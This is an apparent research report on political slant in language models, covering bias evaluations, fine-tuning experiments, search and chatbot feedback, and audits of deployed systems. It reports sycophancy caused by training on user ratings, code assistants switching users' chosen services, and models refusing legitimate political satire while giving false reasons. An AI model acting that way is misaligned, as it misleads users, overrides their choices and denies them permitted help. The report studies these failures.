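Instead of comparing two answers, OpenAI grades each answer against a list of faults. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a set of about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, written from different political perspectives. On border policy, they range from a question about "racist border militarization" through a neutral one to a question that says the country is "being invaded". GPT-5 gives each answer a score from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. It looks for five faults:

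- dismissing the user's political view
- amplifying the user's view with charged language
- presenting a political opinion as the model's own
- covering only one side when the user did not ask for that
- refusing a political question without a valid reason

The GPT-5 models' bias scores were about 30 percent lower than those of the older GPT-4o and o3, whose worst scores were 0.107 and 0.138. OpenAI found little or no bias on neutral or mildly slanted questions. Emotionally charged questions produced moderate bias, and liberal ones had a stronger effect than conservative ones. Even the reference answers OpenAI wrote did not score zero, so a low score does not precisely measure how much slant remains.

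A 30 percent improvement from one generation to the next helps users, but it is weak evidence for any particular technique because GPT-5 differs from its predecessors in many ways. Post-training, instructions or a different corpus could each have reduced the score.

Critics have also questioned whether the test measures objectivity. Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views*, argued that OpenAI's paper, read closely, reveals something different from the objectivity it talks about. Two of the five faults, dismissing a user's view and amplifying it, do concern how the model treats the person asking, so a model could avoid both and still give wrong figures on asylum.

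Anthropic's standard has a different weakness. Equal effort is clearly the right aim when a user asks for the best case for each side. But Anthropic's test set also includes requests to evaluate the evidence for a claim, and on some factual questions the evidence favours one side. An honest model would then give a stronger answer to one prompt in the pair and might lose points for it. Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025) also treats true political neutrality as impossible but sets out eight ways to approximate it. It recommends more research on which of these are feasible and which ones users value.

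### Teaching a model where the slant in its examples comes from

Post-training can add slant as well as remove it, and Olmo 3's fine-tuning examples leaned much further left than its web text. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a provider that has only slanted examples can still train a model to give even-handed answers. With each example, the provider tells the model what kind of editor would approve of it. Once the model has learned how answers vary with the editor, the provider asks for an answer that an unbiased editor would approve of.

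The researchers wrote 3,240 new pairs of political prompts in the style of Anthropic's test. For each prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a response in one of four editorial profiles: strongly progressive, moderately progressive, moderately conservative or strongly conservative. The researchers then fine-tuned three versions of Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on these responses. The first version was trained without labels, the second with the correct profile label for each response, and the third with shuffled labels, to check whether any benefit came simply from having more text in the prompt.

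The researchers tested the models on Anthropic's 1,350 pairs, using the label "UNBIASED". Neither the pairs nor the label had appeared in training. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the answers, and the researchers repeated the training five times from different random starting points.

| Version of Llama 3.1 | Even-handedness | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, told to be unbiased | 82.0% | 8.7% |
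| Trained on slanted responses without labels | 49.8% | 3.8% |
| Trained with shuffled labels | 49.4% | 3.5% |
| Trained with correct labels | 64.8% | 0.5% |

The correct labels raised even-handedness by 15 points and the shuffled labels made no difference, so the model must have used the meaning of the labels. This well-controlled experiment shows that a change in post-training alone can alter political slant. Fine-tuning on the slanted responses without labels lowered even-handedness by 32 points, and the correct labels recovered a little less than half of that, so a developer who could leave out the slanted responses would do better to do so.

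The version without labels was trained on both progressive and conservative responses, yet it was far less even-handed than the original model. Balancing left-leaning and right-leaning documents in a corpus may therefore not make a model even-handed. If the documents are one-sided, the model may learn to write one-sidedly for either camp instead of treating both equally.

Harris and colleagues call their results directional, because one Claude model wrote the training responses and a related one graded the answers. The grader may have favoured a familiar style. In a second experiment, they used labels to make a model less likely to agree with users' wrong sums. The share of wrong sums it accepted fell from 48 to 22 percent on average, but the method failed in three of the nine training runs.

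### Eighteen ways to stop a summary from changing the tone

A model can also add a slant when it only summarises someone else's text. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four models from three families summarise 1,000 Amazon product reviews and 1,000 news interviews. Another model labelled each original and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. On average, the label changed in 21.86 percent of cases. In one example, a mixed review of a tablet became a negative summary. Most changes were to or from neutral, and reversals between positive and negative were rare.

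Some of these changes may be labelling errors. The labelling model agreed with customers' star ratings 92 percent of the time. If its errors on a review and on the summary were independent, up to 15 percent of the pairs with no change in tone would seem to have changed. Most of the models scored between 14 and 16 percent on reviews. The errors on a text and its summary probably overlap, which would reduce the problem, but the true rate could still be well below 21.86 percent.

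That figure was measured before any attempt to correct the models. Alessa and colleagues then tried 18 methods, 15 of them on the summaries and three on a separate fact-checking task. The simplest was to tell the model to be unbiased and preserve the tone. The table gives the share of summaries whose tone changed, without and with that instruction.

| Model | Reviews, before | Reviews, after | News, before | News, after |
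|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 14.9% | 24.0% | 22.1% | 20.9% |
| Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) | 14.5% | 15.2% | 21.9% | 21.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | 34.5% | 25.5% | 26.2% | 24.9% |

On news, the instruction helped all three models by about one point. On reviews, it helped Phi-3-mini a great deal but made the smaller Llama much worse. All 15 of the more elaborate methods also reduced the changes in tone on reviews for Phi-3-mini and increased them for the smaller Llama. A provider therefore cannot assume that a method that worked on one model will work on another.

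For the larger Llama, the best method on reviews was to make negative words less likely as the model wrote. This lowered the share of summaries that changed the tone from 14.5 to 13.6 percent, but raised the share that drew much more on the beginning of the text than on the middle from 7.0 to 18.4 percent. The method also adds its own slant, since a provider that used it for every summary might pass the tone test and still soften reports of a famine or a fraud.

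The four models were small or old even in 2025, and newer ones may follow such instructions much more reliably. The test also measured tone, which is only loosely related to political slant or stereotypes. Its most lasting lesson is probably that reducing one kind of bias can increase another, so providers have to measure several kinds at once.

### Does the training carry over to new situations?

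A provider can train a model to do well on a known test much more easily than it can change the model's general behaviour. In May 2026, Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic published *Teaching Claude Why*, a set of experiments on older Claude models. When they trained a model on cases similar to those in a test of misbehaviour, it did better on that test but not on separate audits. The improvement carried over further when the training dealt with reasons, including practice in advising people on ethical dilemmas and documents that explain how Anthropic wants Claude to act and why.

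The experiments concerned misbehaviour in general, so applying them to bias takes some extrapolation. If the pattern holds, a model trained on thousands of paired prompts about American healthcare could score 95 percent on Anthropic's test and still give one-sided answers in a long conversation about Danish asylum law. A developer might do better by training the model on explanations of why people with opposing views deserve equal help. Harris and colleagues provide a little evidence that training can carry over to new cases, since their model responded sensibly to a label it had never seen, though the test prompts closely resembled the training prompts.

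Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This matters for political slant because character training is one of the two methods Anthropic says it uses to make Claude even-handed.

OpenAI seems to have drawn a similar conclusion about rules and reasons. In October 2026, it restructured its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI dropped much of the detailed guidance on style, reasoning that more capable models need judgement in situations the instructions don't cover. It is also exploring ways to teach models the reasons for its principles.

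The Model Spec is good evidence of what OpenAI intends, but not of how its models behave. OpenAI and Anthropic mainly want to avoid slant that the user did not ask for, rather than all slant. The Model Spec is based on faithfulness to what people want, so a user who asks for a one-sided essay on migration should presumably get one. OpenAI's test also makes an exception for such requests, and Anthropic wants Claude to give the best case for most viewpoints when asked.

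### From test questions to daily use

Nearly all of this evidence comes from benchmarks. Anthropic's test covers mostly American politics and grades only the first answer to one short prompt, so it cannot detect a slant that builds over a conversation. OpenAI started testing in American English, though it says early results from other regions show the same kinds of bias.

OpenAI also applied its grading method to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that less than 0.01 percent of all answers show signs of political bias. This estimate is valuable because it reflects actual use, but the rate among political answers could be much higher. Most people ask ChatGPT about other things, and OpenAI attributes the low rate partly to the rarity of politically slanted questions. If one answer in a hundred were about politics, 0.01 percent of all answers would be 1 percent of the political ones.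 A service that gave a billion answers a day could give up to 100,000 biased ones at the estimated rate.

OpenAI left web search out of its evaluation because separate systems retrieve and select the sources. The evaluation therefore misses any slant that comes from a preference for certain outlets. Khan and colleagues found such a preference in most of the models they tested.

Users can adjust some of this themselves. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* describes settings for tone and custom instructions, which it says do not change the facts in an answer. But the slant that paired prompts reveal is hard to notice from a single conversation. Someone who asks for the case against the Affordable Care Act sees four bullet points and has no way of knowing that a request for the case in favor produced three paragraphs.

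## Records of user behaviour: search clicks and chatbot feedback

Bias that no single user notices might still show up in the behaviour of millions. Search companies have long used data on this behaviour to improve their rankings. According to premise 3, chatbots, which offer one answer instead of a list, have lost this source of correction. Researchers can test both claims with records of what people click, rate and type.

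### How a search engine learns from clicks

Search engines can use clicks as evidence of which pages helped, even when users don't rate them. Researchers call such evidence implicit feedback. Suppose someone searches for the results of Denmark's migration policy, opens the third link, returns to the list after four seconds, then opens the fifth link and doesn't come back. Her clicks suggest that the third page disappointed her and that the fifth probably helped. One person's clicks prove little, but ranking software can add up the clicks of everyone who typed a similar query and move pages up or down.

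An antitrust case against Google made many of the details public. In its ruling on remedies, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) describes how Google records which links people click, how long they hover over a link, and whether and how quickly they return to the results. Navboost, one of the company's main ranking systems, uses 13 months of these records. Microsoft's Bing would need more than 17 years to collect as much data.

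The court found that user data directly improves the quality of search results, and it ordered Google to share some of it with competitors. The head of DuckDuckGo, a smaller search engine, testified that the data could speed up its work by years, especially on rare queries. Google and the US Department of Justice have appealed. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that they asked for a hearing as early as 9 December. Google wants the whole monopoly verdict overturned and argues that it competed on the merits, according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). Even if Google wins, the evidence on how it uses clicks to improve its ranking will still be useful.

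The part of premise 3 about search is therefore true for relevance. The court had no reason to ask whether clicks also make the results less slanted.

### Correcting for position

A Google document in the case describes searches as producing "crystal-clear user feedback: this search result is better than that one". Clicks are less clear than that, because people tend to click results near the top of the list whatever their quality. This is position bias, and the examination model is a simple way to describe it:

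probability of a click = probability that the user looks at the position × probability that the result attracts a user who looks

Suppose search results list a ministry's page first and an independent study second. Every user looks at the first result, and 20 percent click it. Only 30 percent look at the second result, but 40 percent of those users click it.

| Result | Looked at | Attractive | Clicks per search |
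|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry's page, first | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| Independent study, second | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.12 |

In 1,000 searches, the ministry's page gets 200 clicks and the study 120, although people who look at the study are twice as likely to click it. Ranking by raw clicks would keep the ministry's page on top, where it would continue to get more clicks. To correct for this, the engine divides each result's clicks per search by the chance that someone looked at it. The ministry's page then scores 0.20 / 1.0 = 0.2 and the study 0.12 / 0.3 = 0.4, so the study moves up.

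The engine can't directly measure which results people looked at, but it can estimate this by swapping the two results in a random share of searches. The study would get 400 clicks per 1,000 searches in first place and 120 in second. Since the study hasn't changed, the ratio of 0.3 must come from its position. The estimate assumes a result is equally attractive in either position, which may be wrong if people trust a page more because it comes first.

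### Do clicks reduce slant?

Even with a perfect correction, clicks only measure what attracts people, and people may be attracted to what they already believe. Suppose 60 percent of people who search for Danish migration policy favour strict rules and 40 percent oppose them. People who look at an article click it with probability 0.5 if it takes their side and 0.2 if it takes the other side. An article in favour of strict rules then has an attractiveness of 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.38, and an article against them has 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.32.

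An engine that ranks by attractiveness puts the majority's article first. If the chances that a user looks at the first and second results are again 1.0 and 0.3, that article gets 0.38 clicks per search and the other gets 0.096. The ranking turns a difference of about a fifth in attractiveness into a fourfold difference in readers, even if nobody at the search company favours either side.

Experiments suggest that people favour search results they agree with. *Google, How Should I Vote?* (2024) reviews one in which users of mock search pages preferred messages that matched their attitudes and spent longer on them. In another, which tracked eye movements, participants on both the left and the right tended to select links that supported their own views.

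The same problem arises when a question has a correct answer. *Belief Dynamics in Web Search* used yes-or-no medical questions on which physicians agreed, such as whether congestive heart failure is a heart attack. People's prior beliefs affected how they searched, and searching changed those beliefs only slightly. According to the study, these search choices, combined across many people, can skew rankings that learn from them.

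Records of real searches are more reassuring about the rankings, though not about the clicks. For *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (2022), Robertson, Green and colleagues asked American volunteers to install a browser extension during the 2018 and 2020 elections. It saved the Google results each person saw, and the researchers also collected the links people followed and the rest of their browsing. They scored news sites from −1 (shared only by Democrats on Twitter) to 1 (shared only by Republicans). The table gives the gap between the average strong Republican and the average strong Democrat.

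| | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| News in their Google results | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| Google results they followed | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| All the news they visited | 0.206 | 0.134 |

On this scale, the *Washington Post* and the *New York Times* are 0.026 apart, and Fox News and the further-right Breitbart are 0.134 apart. Google thus showed the two groups fairly similar news, and their own choices widened the gap. In 2020, about 7 percent of participants made 90 percent of the clicks on unreliable sites.

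A ranking that learned from clicks was therefore less partisan than the clicks themselves. Opposing clicks may partly cancel out when combined, and Google also uses other signals, including scores from human raters. Robertson and colleagues did not test these explanations. Determining whether clicks made the results more or less slanted would require comparing the ranking with one that had learned without them.

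Search may still broaden what people read. *Google, How Should I Vote?* also cites studies of online news that link search engine use to less selective reading and a wider range of outlets. This supports the idea that a list of links exposes people to other views, but not that users' clicks train the engine to give fair results.

### What a thumbs-down leaves open

Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *NExT-Search* why it is harder for chatbots that search the web to learn from their users. Such a chatbot splits the question into smaller ones, retrieves passages for each, and writes an answer from them. The user sees the finished answer and can typically press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or write a short comment.

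A thumbs-down on a chatbot's answer does not show which step went wrong. When a user rejects a one-sided answer about Danish migration policy, the system may have split the question badly, for instance by asking how many people arrived but not how many found work. It may instead have retrieved only the ministry's pages, or retrieved a critical study and left it out of the answer. Each of these faults needs a different repair. In ordinary search, a quick return to the results at least points to a particular page.

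Dai and colleagues propose two ways to recover the lost detail. In "User Debug Mode", people could correct the smaller questions, rate the retrieved documents and edit the answer, perhaps for payment. In "Shadow User Mode", a software agent that has learned a person's preferences would give this feedback for them. Theirs is a perspective paper, so they test neither mode. The second mode looks risky for political questions, because an agent that has learned which articles a person likes could ask for more of the same at every step.

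They also think that AI search had not yet succeeded on a large scale mainly because of the loss of feedback. That was already doubtful in the spring of 2025, when OpenAI put ChatGPT's users at 500 million a week in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, though many of them were not using it to search.

Besides collecting thumbs-down ratings, a provider can log each step in producing an answer. An engineer who reads the log of a bad answer can often see whether the critical study was among the retrieved pages, but the provider has no cheap, automatic way to do this for millions of answers. When the model answers without searching, the log is less useful because the fault could lie in the training corpus or in post-training, and neither leaves a trace in the conversation.

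Some feedback from search clicks also reaches chatbots indirectly. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, Google considered pretraining its Gemini models on click data but decided the benefits were not worth the cost, and witnesses from Microsoft and OpenAI said their companies don't do it either. But when a chatbot fetches pages through a search engine, past clicks have helped decide which pages come up first. The chatbot benefits from what earlier searchers found useful, but may also pick up their preference for articles on their own side. This feedback will shrink if people ask chatbots instead of clicking links.

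### The choices chatbot users have

Chatbot users do have choices. Someone who dislikes an answer can rate it, have the chatbot write another, rephrase the question, ask for the opposing case, open the cited pages or try a different chatbot. OpenAI also sometimes shows people two answers side by side and asks which they prefer. Search engines and chatbots have also become harder to distinguish, since Google now puts AI answers above its links and EU regulators have had to consider whether ChatGPT is a search engine.

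Choosing among search links helps more against a slant than choosing among rewritten chatbot answers. Ten links usually come from several authors who may disagree, and the user can see the alternatives before choosing. Rewritten answers all come from the same model, so if it leans to one side, most of them will probably lean the same way, however much the wording varies.

Rephrasing works better when the user knows what is missing. A user who has never heard of a dispute over employment figures, for example, has no reason to ask for them. General suspicion doesn't help much, since sceptical wording made only a slight difference in Guerra and colleagues' experiments with misleading pages.

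Citations in chatbot answers bring back some of the variety of a search results page. However, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) note in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* that users seldom open these links, and that it is unclear what a click would mean. A person might open a source because she doubts the answer or because she likes it and wants more.

Many people apparently stay with a product because they have never tried another, though switching is easy in theory. In an experiment discussed by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, researchers paid Google users to make Bing their default search engine for two weeks. A third of those who accepted kept Bing afterwards, and nearly two-thirds of these said that it was better than they had expected. Switching chatbots may do little about political slant, since the models that Ceron and colleagues tested mostly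 leaned the same way on migration.

### How much feedback chatbots get

Few users press the rating buttons. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, examined nine weeks of records from a coding assistant that Google's programmers use. The 372 people in their sample had about 6,300 conversations with it, totalling about 36,000 turns. They rated about 200 of those turns, or 0.6 percent.

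If people rated a general chatbot's answers equally often, and one answer in a hundred were about politics, a million answers would produce 60 ratings of political answers. A company with hundreds of millions of users would still collect many of these ratings, but the people who rate answers, and the moments when they do so, are not typical.

Providers can instead look for feedback in what people type. Nam and colleagues used a language model to classify the tone of each message that followed an answer, on the theory that people scold and thank a chatbot much as they would a colleague. The model detected a positive or negative tone in about 8 percent of turns, more than 13 times as many as had ratings. About seven in eight of the turns with a detected tone were negative. The model's labels matched those of human readers in 75 percent of a sample. But the researchers warn that a user may be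 frustrated by a correct answer or satisfied with one that is subtly wrong.

Conversations with general chatbots contain more of this feedback. For *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled praise, complaints, corrections, requests for clarification and rephrased questions in 108 conversations from two public collections, WildChat and LMSYS. In the WildChat conversations, 85 of the 86 user messages from the fifth onwards contained feedback, nearly always negative. Rephrasing a question to a chatbot is similar to returning to the results of a search, and a provider can learn from both.

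Learning from this feedback has proved difficult, however. When Liu and colleagues asked a small commercial model to sort the messages into their six categories, it was right only 49 percent of the time. Praise was also a poor guide to quality. Users often praised a model for going along with an improper request, so a company that simply rewarded praised answers would teach the model to comply with such requests.

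The researchers therefore concentrated on complaints. They had a stronger model rewrite the criticised answers, using either the complaint or only the original question. On the LMSYS conversations, an automatic judge preferred the answer based on the complaint only 48 percent of the time when it was shown the complaint, and 19 percent when it was not. Training a model on answers that took complaints into account improved its performance on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

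Chang and colleagues looked for feedback that doesn't depend on words. They recorded the mouse and eye movements of 59 paid volunteers who were questioning chatbots about topics from Wikipedia. A program then predicted which of two answers a person would prefer. It was right about 55 percent of the time when it used the text alone, hardly better than guessing, and 64 percent of the time when it also used the mouse and eye movements. Mouse movements helped most with long answers, because people had to scroll.

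Tracking which paragraphs users linger over could give providers something like the clicks they have lost, though it would somewhat reduce users' privacy. It would have the same weakness as clicks for measuring bias, because if people linger over paragraphs that agree with them, a model that learns from their attention will write more of those paragraphs.

### Training on heart reactions

Meta has tested training a chatbot on its users' approval. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can hold a finger on a message to give it a heart, which they do for about one message in a thousand. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model, a program that scores answers during training, to predict which messages would get a heart. They then trained three versions of a chatbot, changing only the weight of this score relative to the scores for helpfulness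 and safety, and tested each version on at least a million user prompts.

| Weight of the heart score | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The method increased the number of hearts people gave by 28 percent, but only from about 10 to 13 per 10,000 messages. The answers became more cheerful and less helpful. People often give a heart to a friendly farewell, and the version that put the most weight on hearts learned to say goodbye when users weren't ending the conversation. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

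Two other findings matter more for bias. The reward model was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, and it sometimes penalised justified refusals. Hearts also clustered in companionship, recommendations and personal writing, so they gave little information about how the chatbot handled political disputes. A company that relied on hearts could make slanted answers warmer without reducing their bias.

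Han and colleagues are more optimistic. The lower weight raised approval with only a small downside, and across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's scores closely tracked the hearts that users later gave. User approval can evidently be useful as one signal among several, and the provider has to decide how much weight to give it.

### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

OpenAI got that weight wrong in a product with hundreds of millions of users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made its answers noticeably more sycophantic, or too geared towards pleasing users. The answers flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

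OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the problem to an update that combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. One change added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably increased it further because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

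User approval then misled the company a second time. Before the release, OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The update also did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of those required before a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers and released the update.

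Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI altered the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. A post on its community forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), quotes the company's first explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

This is the clearest case of user approval helping to make a chatbot's answers worse, but OpenAI changed several things at once and published no comparison with a version trained without the ratings, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the ratings contributed. User feedback also helped alert OpenAI to the problem after the release. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considers it risky to train on thumbs-up data at all. OpenAI still says the ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.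 But it has promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when user tests look good.

Sycophancy is a bias that is hard to measure because the slant changes with the user. A sycophantic model would tell supporters of Danish migration policy that the policy works and opponents that it fails. Its answers could look balanced on average, and both groups might press thumbs-up.

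### Satisfaction is not a measure of bias

Two parts of the contrast in premise 3 still hold. A results page shows work by different authors side by side, so a search user can find another view without already knowing it exists. A click is also feedback on a particular page, while a chatbot rating is feedback on an answer that several processes produced together. Search engines therefore have much better feedback on which pages are useful.

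Search clicks have a far smaller advantage over chatbot feedback for detecting slanted results. Clicking an agreeable article and thanking a chatbot for an agreeable answer both show that the reader is satisfied, not that the other side got a fair hearing. The loss of clicks therefore matters less to the argument of Sadeddine and colleagues than premise 3 implies, because clicks were never a dependable remedy for bias. Users of either system can look for other views themselves, but their ordinary behaviour won't correct the slant for everyone else.

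Users can help more when they are asked directly about bias, as when Hall and his coauthors had Republicans and Democrats judge the slant of chatbots' answers. A provider could regularly recruit people with opposing views to judge its chatbot's answers to paired prompts. Outside researchers can run such surveys too, but only the provider can then retrain the model or change its instructions.

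## Audits and incidents: what deployed systems show about provider control

Outside researchers can send models such as ChatGPT and Gemini thousands of requests and look for patterns in the answers, though they cannot retrain the models. Four audits from 2025 and 2026 did this with models from several companies. Users and journalists have also noticed when a company's changes gave its product a new slant.

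### Choosing posts for a feed

Some companies now use language models to choose which posts people see. Bluesky, for example, has launched a feed builder that runs on Claude. *Polarization by Default* (Pagan, Barrie and colleagues, 2026) tested how models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would choose among real posts from Twitter/X, Bluesky and Reddit. In each trial, a model received the text of 100 posts, without authors' names or numbers of likes, and picked the top ten. The six instructions ranged from a bare "Rank these posts" to requests for informative, popular or engaging ones. The study ran 100 trials for each combination of model, platform and instruction, which produced 5,400 rankings covering 540,000 posts in total, counting repeats.

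Software scored how polarising each post was, from 0 to 1. The posts the models chose scored higher than the pool by an average of 0.134 for OpenAI and Google and 0.127 for Anthropic. The difference was 0.21 with the bare instruction and 0.15 when the researchers asked for informative posts. Their averages imply a difference of only about 0.02 when they asked for posts that a general audience would find interesting or make popular, although Pagan and colleagues call the preference for polarising posts universal. The models also favoured news over posts about daily life, which may explain part of the preference, since news is probably more polarising.

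The companies' models differed more on toxic language. When asked for engaging posts, Claude and Gemini chose posts that were more toxic than the pool average by 0.14 and 0.12 on a separate scale from 0 to 1, while OpenAI's model exceeded the average by only 0.03. All three avoided toxic posts when asked for informative ones.

On Twitter/X, left-leaning authors wrote 18 percent of the pool but about 27 percent of the chosen posts. The gap nearly disappeared when the instruction was to choose popular posts, so whoever writes the instruction has some control over it. The researchers had other language models guess the authors' politics, and these models could not place more than a third of them.

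### Code assistants that switch suppliers

A model can also favour certain companies. One of the researchers behind *The Invisible Hand* asked Google's Gemini to fix a bug in a speech-recognition program they had written with Dragonfly, a tool their organisation used for free. Gemini rewrote the program to use Google's own paid service, while GPT-3.5 only fixed the bug.

In *The Invisible Hand*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) gave seven models 17,014 programming requests covering 30 tasks that call for an outside service or software library, such as translation or cloud hosting. When DeepSeek-V2.5 wrote speech-recognition programs from scratch, it used Google's service 98.6 percent of the time. For cloud hosting, the seven models used Amazon in more than 30 percent of their programs and Microsoft in 2 percent, although Microsoft had 23 percent of the market and Amazon 32 percent. Market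 share is only a rough guide to the models' training data, because public code may contain many more examples for one supplier than for another.

When the request already contained code, the models replaced the user's chosen service in 2 percent of their answers. The researchers showed some of these answers to 50 people with programming or research experience, who judged them acceptable in 87 percent of their votes. Some may have noticed the switch and not minded, so the figure doesn't show how many missed it. But when the researchers pointed out the switch from Dragonfly to Google, 60 percent of the participants thought it undermined the user's right to choose.

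Zhang and colleagues then tried to prevent the switches with instructions, using a smaller set of requests that included many known to cause them. Without extra instructions, the models switched services in 30 percent of answers on average. Asking for a fair and objective answer raised this to 44 percent, while telling the model to keep the user's service lowered it to 10 percent. A provider that only tells its model to be unbiased could therefore make this problem worse. All seven models are old, and newer ones may respond differently.

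### State-controlled outlets in news citations

*Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (Carragher, 2026) compared the news outlets that seven AI systems cite with the outlets people visit. In the median country, Gemini's citations were 2.08 times as concentrated as people's visits, and Grok's were 1.23 times as concentrated. The study measures concentration by summing the squared percentage shares, an index that competition regulators use. If four outlets each get a quarter of a country's traffic, the index is 4 × 25² = 2,500. If an AI system gives one of them 70 percent of its citations and the others 10 percent each, the index is 70² + 3 × 10² = 5,200, which is 2.08 times as high, the same ratio as Gemini's.

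Carragher studied how often Perplexity, Gemini and GPT models cite state-controlled media, using a public collection of real questions to these systems. When people asked in their country's own language, the systems cited the country's state-controlled outlets 1.65 times as often as commercial outlets with the same traffic. For these questions, 16.7 percent of the citations to the country's news outlets went to state-controlled outlets, compared with 6.0 percent for questions in English. A separate, larger dataset, collected with English questions, showed no clear preference for state-controlled outlets.

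The figure of 1.65 comes from only 2,961 citations in 16 countries, and Russia and China account for most of the effect. It is also weaker evidence of favouritism towards state media than it seems, because state-controlled outlets' share of citations almost matched their share of traffic (1.01 times), while commercial outlets got only 0.61 times theirs. This is possibly because commercial publishers block AI crawlers or charge for their articles, though Carragher did not test this. If so, creators are changing the balance of sources in AI answers by withholding their work, and providers could partly restore it by paying for access.

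### Refusing to criticise repressive governments

A model's slant can also show in what it declines to write. The Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, describes an audit it ran in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). In March 2026, the Board asked ten models from six companies for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions in ten places. The authorities actively punish such criticism in five of them (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) but not in the other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). All the requests were in English and came from Australia.

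| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| All ten models | 14% | 34% |

The Associated Press article *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (ABC News, 2026) illustrates the result with Claude, which would make a pamphlet against Donald Trump or King Charles but not against the king of Thailand or China's leader. Claude sometimes said it could not make such material about any political leader, which was untrue. The Board warns that a model's stated reasons are not reliable evidence of why it refused.

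Local law can't fully explain these refusals, because Taiwan had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places despite its strong protection of free speech. A developer might defend some of the refusals as protection for users, since a flyer against the Thai king can put its author in prison, but that defense hardly applies to the Board's example of a person planning a lawful protest in Brisbane.

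### Shared slants and differences between companies

If every company's models lean the same way, the cause is probably something the companies share. They train on much of the same web text, use similar post-training methods and retrieve pages from overlapping sources. The preference for polarised posts fits this explanation, since the three companies' averages are almost identical. The news citations fit it too. Carragher calculates that if AI systems resembled one another only because they all followed readers' traffic, the correlation between any two systems' rankings of outlets would be about 0.26, but the actual figure was 0.65.

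Pagan and colleagues attribute the shared preferences to common training data, which would support premise 1. But their audit can't separate the effect of the data from that of similar post-training. It also can't rule out an effect of the task's wording, because they always asked for the most "relevant" posts. A shared slant also doesn't show that providers are unable to remove it, because perhaps none of them has tried.

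When models differ, the web is a less likely explanation, because all the companies can collect most of it. The gap in refusals between restrictive and permissive places was 43 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, one point for GPT-5.2 and zero for Grok 4 Fast. If some companies can offer a model with little or no gap, others presumably can too. The two Gemini models are stronger evidence, because Google made both and only one has the gap. The Board suspects that training text explains some of the weaker differences and post-training explains the more consistent ones.

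This supports premise 4, with two qualifications. A company may not know which of its many decisions caused a difference, so it may not know how to copy a competitor's result. Removing one slant can also come with fewer refusals of violent requests. Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash, which refused no flyers or limericks, refused only 73 and 72 percent of requests to justify or satirise violence against leaders, while the other models refused more than 90 percent. This trade-off is avoidable, since GPT-5.2 treated the two groups of places alike and still refused nearly all the violent requests.

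### Google's pictures of people

Audits compare finished products, so they can only suggest what caused a slant, but sometimes the company names the cause. In February 2024, Google's Gemini app began generating images of people. Gizmodo (2024) reported that it produced Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings and apparently refused to make images of white people. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) reported that critics, including Elon Musk, called Google "woke". Google paused the feature about three weeks after the launch.

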